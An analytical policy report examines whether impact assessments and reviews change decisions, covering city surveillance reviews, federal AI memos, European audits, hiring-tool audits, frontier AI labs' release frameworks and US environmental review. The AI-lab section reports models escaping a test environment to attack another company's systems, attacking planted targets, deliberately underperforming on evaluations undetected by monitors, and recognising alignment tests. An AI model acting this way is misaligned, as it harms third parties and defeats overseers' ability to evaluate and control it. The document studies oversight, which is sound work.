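Unenforced conditions can still have an effect, since most officers probably follow most rules, especially ones that are easy to follow. But a condition whose effect nobody can verify should not count as a proven change. In Seattle, review may have changed two of 31 decisions, by ending gunshot detection and limiting searches of license plate data. The Inspector General has since recommended that police thoroughly justify each plate search and make sure that searches follow the policy, so it is unclear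 how well the limit worked. Without the limit, the share of decisions that review changed falls from 6% to 3%, and the decision to end gunshot detection may have been about money.

### Whether annual reports have stopped a tool

No council in Seattle, Oakland, San Francisco or San Diego is known to have ended the use of a tool because of what a department wrote in its annual report. Oakland came closest in 2021, when the lack of reports helped persuade its commission to recommend a two-year ban on plate readers. San Diego's council votes again on approved tools, which should be a stronger check, but it renewed its plate readers in December 2025 and canceled them only after news that an officer may have misused them.

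One reason is that the department writes the report and has little incentive to include evidence against its own tool. Independent reviewers do better, but Seattle's reviewers published their findings on the camera program a year after the council voted to expand it.

The other reason is that a tool usually stays in use if nobody acts. A council member who reads a worrying report has to find a majority to stop a system that officers already rely on. An expiry date reverses this, because the police then need a majority to continue. Berkeley extended its plate readers for 12 months, so the police there will have to persuade the council to renew them in 2027.

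## Laws under which a missing or poor assessment can stop a system

Under some laws, if an organization hasn't completed a required assessment or has done it badly, using the system is unlawful or the organization has to switch it off. These laws can take a system out of use without a new vote against it. Canada's directive has no such rule. US environmental law is closer, since courts can halt a project over a deficient review.

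The threat of stopping a system works only if somebody notices the missing assessment and is willing to act. Who that is varies a lot between laws.

| Law or rule | What an organization must have | Who can act if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| White House memos on federal AI | Safeguards for high-impact uses, including an impact assessment | The agency that uses the system |
| UK and EU data protection law | An impact assessment before high-risk use of personal data | The data protection regulator or a court |
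| New York City's hiring law | An independent bias audit less than a year old | The city's consumer protection agency |

### Two federal deadlines

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has twice given federal agencies a deadline to adopt safeguards for certain AI systems or stop using them. The first came from *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2024 memo that gave agencies until December 1 of that year to do this for any AI that affected people's rights or safety.

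Agencies reported 227 such uses that December, and OMB gave 206 of them (91%) up to another year, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). The impact assessment was among the safeguards that agencies most often needed more time to complete. When deciding on extensions, OMB considered whether turning off a system would interrupt critical government work, which made a mass shutdown unlikely from the start.

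The Trump administration replaced the memo on April 3, 2025, with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo kept most of the safeguards but applied them to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on things like civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies had 365 days to test these systems, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight and appeals, and collect feedback. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not meet these requirements.

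On paper, the impact assessment requires an agency to state the expected benefit with evidence, describe the data, and set out possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, so that official can't easily claim later not to have known about a problem the reviewer raised.

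But an agency can avoid the requirements in several ways. It can run a pilot of limited size and duration, which is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. It can decide that a use isn't high-impact. Or the chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The same officer is responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency, and so has a reason to excuse systems from the requirements.

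### What agencies did in April 2026

The 2025 inventory lists about 3,600 uses of AI, excluding those at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 that agencies classed as high-impact, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Many of the high-impact uses were still in development or on trial, so only some were at risk from the deadline.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their inventories from before and after the deadline.

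| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Retired 4 high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and filled in the compliance fields for 90 others |
| State | Retired 1 high-impact pilot, and listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabeled 2 uses as not high-impact, and waived one safeguard for another use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled 1 use as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
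| Labor | Paused or ended an unstated number of uses |
| NASA | Removed an unstated number of uses, and had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| General Services Administration | Ended none, and gave no risk levels in its inventory |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

That makes five known uses stopped or rolled back, three relabeled and one waived. The five are about 1% of the 445 high-impact uses. The Veterans Affairs figures give a better denominator because they count high-impact uses in operation before the deadline. The department withdrew four of about 94, or 4%. All these figures are minimums, since Labor and NASA gave no numbers and some of the largest agencies hadn't reported.

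It is also unclear how many of the five uses the rule stopped. The State Department's use was a pilot, and pilots can be exempt. Veterans Affairs may have had other reasons to drop its four. About 9% of all uses in the 2025 inventory were already retired, which suggests agencies abandon AI tools fairly often anyway.

Relabeling had a larger effect than the waivers. Two of the three relabeled uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant probably isn't the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. More importantly, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided 110 uses were not high-impact although they fell into categories the memo presumes are high-impact. That is one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution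 found that many agencies gave the same reason, that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, thinks the phrase could serve as a loophole, because most of the government's risky AI informs a human who then decides. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all, which is easier to answer.

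The Department of Homeland Security is an example of how little happens to an agency that doesn't report. Its immigration and other officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their biometrics against a database. The department classed this use as high-impact but had published no update when FedScoop reported on the deadline. It had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain the delay. But the public could not tell whether the app had met the requirements, and only the department itself had a duty to switch it off.

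### South Wales Police and face recognition

A British court found a police force's assessment of its live face recognition system inadequate, and the force stopped using the system for a time. South Wales Police began trials of the system in 2017, using cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and software to compare them with a watchlist. The cameras scanned Ed Bridges, a former local councillor, while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff that December, and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade the following March. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty.

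British data protection law required the police to complete a data protection impact assessment, which has to cover the risks to people's rights and the measures to reduce them. Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. The judges would find a breach only if the police had worked from a "demonstrably false" premise or in a way that was "clearly lacking". *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, an article on the barristers' blog Panopticon, described the police's documents as just about passing.

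The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on August 11, 2020. Bridges and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had criticized the assessment for overlooking people who were not on a watchlist and for barely discussing privacy. The judges thought some of this criticism was unfair, because the assessment discussed the right to privacy and openly stated that the police wanted to process as many faces as possible (*R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, 2020).

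The assessment failed because it concluded that the police would be acting lawfully. The judges had already decided otherwise, because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. One watchlist category was "persons where intelligence is required". The assessment described where the police had already used the cameras, such as concerts and indoor arenas, but set no limits on where they could be used. Because it missed these gaps, it could not properly assess the resulting risks or propose ways to reduce them.

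The form was defective because the rules for using the cameras were defective, so rewriting it would not have been enough. The police also needed narrower rules on watchlists and locations. The court separately found that the police had breached their duty to consider equality, because they had not done all they could to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was.

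The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the cameras' effect on his privacy had been disproportionate on the two days in question. They still declared the police's use of the system unlawful, but they did not ban the technology, so the police could start again once they had fixed the problems.

South Wales Police resumed trials of live facial recognition about 19 months after the judgment. The first new trial was in central Cardiff on March 19, 2022, to check for bias (Jacques, 2022, *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*). A senior officer told Jacques that nothing in the judgment had "fundamentally undermined" the use of face recognition. On April 5, 2023, almost 32 months after the judgment, the force announced that it would bring the cameras back because a report had found no risk of bias (ITV News, 2023, *South Wales Police to bring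 back facial recognition cameras*).

The case led the police to test their software for bias, which they had failed to do adequately during the trials, and the judgment required them to limit officers' discretion. But it took a willing claimant, a campaign group and an appeal, and by then the cameras had been in use for three years. The High Court had accepted the same assessment, so most organizations with a mediocre one will probably never be challenged over it.

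### Europe's regulators and the AI Act

Under European data protection law, a regulator can, in principle, stop a system without a lawsuit. An organization that plans to use personal data in a way likely to create a high risk must assess the risk first. If the risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards, the organization must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator then has eight weeks to respond, plus six more in complex cases, and can prohibit the planned use.

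The weakness is that the organization decides whether the remaining risk is high. If it rates the risk high, it faces a delay of up to 14 weeks and a possible ban, which it can avoid by adding a safeguard and rating the risk medium. The safeguard may be a real improvement, as with Canada's mitigation points. But a regulator who receives few requests for consultation can't tell whether organizations are reducing their risks or understating them.

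The EU's AI Act adds a second form, the fundamental rights impact assessment, for public bodies and some private companies that use high-risk AI. They must complete it before first use and send the results to a regulator. Under the Act's original timetable, the rules for new high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, and governments had until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 date to as late as December 2027. Even on the original timetable, the new assessment would have applied for only four months by December 2026, which is too short to show whether it changes decisions.

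### Dutch systems in use without an assessment

The best evidence on how European governments treat such duties comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which despite its name is an auditor and can't order anyone to stop using a system. It first tested nine government algorithms in detail, and six failed to meet basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

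Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) surveyed 70 Dutch government organizations about all their AI. They listed 433 systems, including 120 in use and 167 in trials. The full Dutch report shows how many of those 287 systems had a documented risk assessment.

| Risk assessment | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Organization didn't know | 74 | 26% |

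Some systems had no assessment because several organizations planned to assess them only when they moved from trial to use. But a third of the systems that organizations themselves rated as high-risk also had none. The figures rely on what the organizations reported, and the auditors did not check the quality of the 132 assessments.

Organizations rated 30 of the 287 systems as high-risk and 155 as minimal. The auditors warned that the AI Act gives organizations a reason to rate their systems low, because it imposes no further duties for minimal-risk systems. Three organizations rated their fingerprint-matching systems differently, as minimal, limited and high risk. They may have used the systems for different purposes, which can justify different ratings, but the spread suggests that the rating also depends on who fills in the form.

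In May 2026, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reported that a police algorithm called iTrechter lacked the data protection impact assessment required by law. iTrechter searches data from license plate cameras for patterns that might indicate crime, and a highway police team uses it to decide which cars to look at more closely. According to the report, the police still controlled most of the risks well or in part. They had to justify each search profile in writing, a public prosecutor had to approve it, and no profile could run for more than a year.

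The police had a working review without the form that the law prescribes, and it may have been stricter than many completed forms. It also had gaps that a proper assessment should have exposed. The template for a new profile had no question about whether the police were allowed to use the data for that purpose, and the procedure did not cover indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking pattern picks out one group more often than others. The police also didn't track what most alerts led to, so nobody could tell how often the algorithm was right. Neither the missing form nor these gaps took iTrechter out of use.

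### New York City's hiring audits and Colorado's law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers, including private companies, from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias in the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected candidate sue under discrimination law.

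For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide whether their own tools qualify. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is ignoring the law or uses no such tool.

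New York City has done little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported that the city's consumer protection agency had received only two complaints about these hiring tools in two years. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations. The agency had also checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

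Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies that use high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to complete an impact assessment every year. Only the state attorney general could have enforced it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but after businesses and the governor who had signed it objected, the legislature postponed it in August 2025 to the end of June 2026 to give lawmakers time to rewrite it.

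### Different systems or better paperwork

Some of the advice lawyers gave after the South Wales case was about how to write the assessment. Gowling WLG's *What do organisations thinking of using facial recognition software need to do* (2020) recommended that every assessment of face recognition assume that the technology affects the right to privacy and is likely to infringe it. A client could follow this advice by changing one paragraph, but an organization that assumes an infringement then has to justify it, which is harder without limits on who goes on the watchlist and where the cameras go.

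Agencies can more easily perfect their assessments without changing anything else when outsiders can't read them. The US Labor Department told OMB that its new impact assessment form "meticulously" outlines how the department follows the rules for high-impact AI, and that it keeps the forms in a "secure repository", FedScoop reported. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs disclosed less about its safeguards in the 2025 inventory than the year before. The department added the missing fields around the April deadline, so the deadline at least improved the public record.

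Review also seems to end some projects before any regulator gets involved. The Dutch organizations had stopped 141 AI systems or trials. When they gave reasons, these included negative opinions from their own legal departments, models that predicted poorly and a lack of staff. The auditors did not publish a count by reason, but the legal departments' role resembles that of the privacy professionals who told Wairimu and colleagues that they could block a project.

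Assessments also take up developers' time. One Dutch organization complained that its developers spent so much time on accountability tasks that it could be "paralyzing", and several organizations didn't know when an assessment was good enough, so they started with short screening forms. Stopping a system can also do harm. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm for assessing care budget applications, the Court of Audit warned that staff would have more manual work and get fewer alerts about possible misuse. If a rule can stop a system, someone needs to compare the system with what will replace it, because whether a form was completed doesn't show which is better.

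## Checklists that AI companies complete before releasing a model

No US law requires an AI company to get approval before it releases a model, and the executives who decide whether to release it have a commercial reason to conclude that the test results are good enough for a launch.

Three of the largest developers publish the rules they apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each list abilities that could cause severe harm, set thresholds for them, and describe what the company should do when a model reaches one.

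### Thresholds, safeguards and sign-off

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the AI itself, automated research | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, evading human control |
| What a threshold triggers | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" | Planned protections, and a published account of the risks | A written case that the risk is acceptable |
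| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

For hacking, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a model as High if it can build working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws that nobody has reported, or can meaningfully help with a complex break-in at a company or industrial site. A model is Critical if it can build such attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

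OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its GPT-6 Astra model against the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so staff built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both.

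This is better evidence than a police department's description of a tool, because the testers saw what the model could do. Companies can't test as directly whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so they rely on substitutes, such as measuring how much better volunteers plan the work with the model's help.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the risk assessment and then inform the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment.

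### Releases that a test result changed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. The company could no longer rule out that the model passed its weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that it did. In one trial, volunteers planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average while those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic added filters that block conversations about such weapons and tightened its security against theft of the model.

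Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them because Sonnet 4 had scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities. The company, date and market were the same for both models, so the test results very probably explain the difference in protections. Few other reviews, in cities or governments, offer such a clean comparison.

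OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a High rating for biological risk and released it in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A month later, Google added safeguards to the Deep Think version of Gemini 2.5 because the model had reached an early warning level for weapons knowledge.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organizations. The company had at first considered the model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Less than three months later, it released a version called Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against questions on sensitive biology. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*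 explains that Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer limits.

Anthropic did the same in November 2026 with Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use. This fits the policy's rules on weapons, which call for filters and let trusted users apply for exemptions. Hacking seems to have been the main reason for holding back Mythos Preview, but it isn't on the policy's current list of thresholds, so executives probably made that decision on their own judgment.

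OpenAI's handling of Astra followed its written thresholds more closely. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on September 1. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it released Astra to selected organizations two days later, with paying users to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

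| Model | What the company found | What changed | Wait before wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Might help with weapons | Filters, tighter security | None known |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | High for biology | Safeguards required at that level | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Too dangerous for the public | Small group of users, then a restricted version | About two months |
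| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical for hacking | Paused work, more monitoring, limited access | About a month |

All four changes were material, since they affected who could use the model or what it could be used for. But the public got some version of every model in the table, and no company is known to have permanently shelved a model because of a threshold. The share of release decisions that testing changed is unknown, because companies don't publish how many models they considered releasing.

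The safeguards also had drawbacks. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded its limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work. Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards because they flagged too many harmless requests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

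It is harder to say how much of Astra's delay came from the test result. Earlier that summer, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The attack also showed a limit of release checklists, since it happened while OpenAI was still testing the models. The company now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use a model like Astra internally, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

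### Rules that changed as models approached them

A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, often within weeks of needing them.

| Date | Change | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | It released Opus 4 under that standard 8 days later |
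| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | 14 days earlier, it had written that one threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of weapons | It released Fable 5 14 days later |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI announced that it would change its framework | It released Astra 16 days later |

The timing of Anthropic's revision to its weapons threshold is suspicious but doesn't prove a motive. Companies learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, and Anthropic says it made the revision to track the real threat better.

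The February change was the most important. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original version included a commitment to pause if necessary. Anthropic now distinguishes between the steps it expects to take whatever its competitors do and the stricter steps it recommends for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow on its own.

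Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. That could be true, though Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. But Anthropic could use the argument whenever a pause would put it at a disadvantage, since it will almost always have a competitor. It does promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, but that will probably rarely apply while OpenAI and Google are close behind.

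The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework also has a clause on responding to competitors, which AiNews called a subtle but important shift. In that revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, saying that it no longer fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, so the companies disagree about whether to track this kind of risk.

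*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 forum post by another critic, warned that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to a Critical model. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might be Critical and was writing new security requirements while its staff worked on the model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is evidence that companies sometimes move thresholds for reasons other than to avoid crossing them. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the speed, one year would bring two years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

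In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold. Yet on November 10 it announced in a share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, states that this model does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain".

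Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to more security research, complete logs of critical development work and outside review of its risk reports. It doesn't require a pause, so the company could release a model the same week it announced that it had crossed the threshold.

### Late reports and tests that models recognize

Companies have sometimes published their safety results after releasing a model, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a short first safety document. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Outsiders therefore had no safety report to examine, and possibly object to, before either model was in use.

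The tests are also getting less reliable. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Models now often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that its models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

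This matters most for tests of how a model behaves. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets nearby to see whether the models would attack those instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognized the trap. OpenAI also found that when researchers pushed Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so deliberately without the monitors noticing.

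Companies can therefore trust a test that finds a dangerous ability more than one that doesn't, because a model that fails to break into a hardened browser may not have tried. Unfortunately, the less reliable result lets a company release a model with fewer safeguards.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft also reviews how customers plan to use its AI, a process closer to a city's review of a surveillance tool. Employees must report a planned use to the company's responsible AI staff if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The reviewers can recommend conditions or advise against the project.

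The best-known refusals are early ones that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described in 2019. He said the company had declined to supply facial recognition for a California police agency's cars and body cameras because it would probably have led officers to stop innocent women and members of minorities more often. Microsoft had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a democracy watchdog, rated "not free", but had agreed to supply it to a US prison. Smith gave these examples himself, so they probably show the company at its best.

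Custom Neural Voice can imitate a real person's voice, and a later sensitive-use review led Microsoft to limit who could buy it and for which purposes. Microsoft has published how many cases it reviews, but there seems to be no public count of those it refused or changed. The cities' records have the same gap, but their public votes at least let outsiders see the refusals.

### What outsiders can see and stop

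Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced in November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

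Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders more freedom, at least on paper. The company compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners are backed by a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds and needs Anthropic's consent to stay. Both arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether they change release decisions.

Anthropic's policy also calls for outside review of some risk reports. The reviewers get a report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the company has made its decision. Anthropic says it is trying to move the review earlier.

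State laws also don't require developers to get a model approved before release. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which should make late reports rarer. New York legislators passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Changes agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that ban with disclosure rules closer to California's.

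California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in it. OpenAI already has two documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, and the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond them. This may be a sensible way to handle different legal definitions, but it could also make the more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

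### Whether the decision to release comes first

Critics argue that companies decide when to launch a model and then fit the safety case to that date. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and an employee told the paper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the schedule was tight but denied that it had cut corners on the tests.

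The team that ran those tests may have lost influence since then. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that this left no single team with the whole picture. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that research leaders for each risk report to its head of safety. In either case, the risk assessors work for people who want to release the model.

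The companies reply that they have slowed down when they needed to. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview, a valuable product, from most customers for about two months. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, although it was competing with Anthropic and Google.

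Both accounts can be right, because a company can commit to releasing a model and still use the tests to decide when and how. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical, it was already testing safeguards for "a deployment of these capabilities". It had probably already decided to release Astra in some form, and the tests affected the date, the safeguards and who got the hacking tools.

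## Longer records: environmental reviews, ethics boards and surgical checklists

Governments and hospitals required people to answer set questions about highways, medical studies and operations long before anyone asked such questions about AI, so researchers have had time to follow thousands of these decisions and, in surgery, to count deaths.

### How US environmental review works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, requires US federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects before they build, fund or permit it. The most detailed study is an environmental impact statement. The agency publishes a draft that compares the proposal with alternatives, including taking no action. It then takes public comments and issues a final statement and a decision.

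GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cites an estimate that less than 1% of NEPA reviews are impact statements and about 95% are categorical exclusions. An exclusion is a short finding that an action is of a kind that normally does no significant harm. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that agencies used an exclusion for 91% of about 32,000 energy reviews. Solar projects with more capacity tended to get closer study, so agencies seem to review larger projects in more depth.

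Under NEPA, opponents can sue over a poor environmental impact statement, and a court can halt the project until the agency fixes it. But NEPA gives courts no power to demand a particular decision, so an agency that has described the harm properly can still choose the harmful option.

Agencies did not take environmental impact statements very seriously at first. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that state highway departments drafted 423 statements in the summer of 1971, most of them under 15 pages. The statements became longer and more careful as courts began to stop projects and a White House council issued increasingly detailed guidance, though the original law had provided for neither kind of enforcement. Congress set page limits in 2023 because of the statements' length, but 35% of newer energy statements still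 exceed 300 pages.

### Whether the statements change projects

In *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, Ruple and Capone studied 16 land-use plans that the Bureau of Land Management revised between 2004 and 2014. Each plan covers a large area of Colorado, Montana, Utah or Wyoming and required an environmental impact statement. The new plans were more protective than the old ones.

| Average acres per plan | Old plan | New plan | Change | Share of change made after the public draft |
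|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to off-road driving | 616,202 | 205,709 | −67% | Under 1% |
| Open to drilling on standard terms | 567,856 | 421,125 | −26% | 36% |
| Open to drilling, but with no equipment on the surface | 209,533 | 359,017 | +71% | 32% |
| Closed to drilling | 171,845 | 245,063 | +43% | 37% |

The number of wells and jobs that the agency expected rose slightly, so the extra protection had no measurable economic cost.

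It is harder to say how much of the protection came from the review, because the agency had to revise its old plans under a different law and would probably have tightened some rules anyway. The last column is a better guide to the effect of public comment, which seems to have added about a third of the new limits on drilling. As with the cities' use policies, that share would be too low if the first draft was already cautious. The study also tested 14 measures without adjusting for the number of tests. Only the off-road result would remain statistically significant under the strictest adjustment, and the agency made nearly all of that change before the public saw a draft.

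An earlier study by the same two researchers more usefully compared what oil and gas companies first proposed with what the agency finally approved. The approved projects did substantially less damage, especially in how much land they disturbed. Projects also improved more when the statement considered a broader range of alternatives. Some companies may have asked for more than they needed, as police departments can, which would exaggerate the effect.

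Rushing a draft seems to delay the final plan. Three of the 16 plans needed a supplement because their drafts had missed something. Those drafts were ready 31% faster than the others, but the plans took about a year longer to finish.

### Delays, lawsuits and canceled projects

Bennon and Wilson followed 355 large energy and transportation projects whose final statements came out between 2010 and 2018. By fall 2022, 47% were operating, 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning and 14% had been canceled.

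The 14% is a poor measure of what review stopped. Sponsors also cancel projects when money runs out or an election changes the government's priorities. The researchers counted only projects that reached a final statement, so they missed any that sponsors gave up on during review, like the tools that City A's departments dropped.

Opponents sued over 28% of the projects, and 89 of the 100 lawsuits claimed a NEPA violation. They sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, the highest rate, and half of the pipelines, so a law meant to protect the environment also slows down clean energy. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that agencies won about 80% of the appealed cases it covered. But a failed lawsuit can still help opponents of a public project, who may only need to delay it until the next election.

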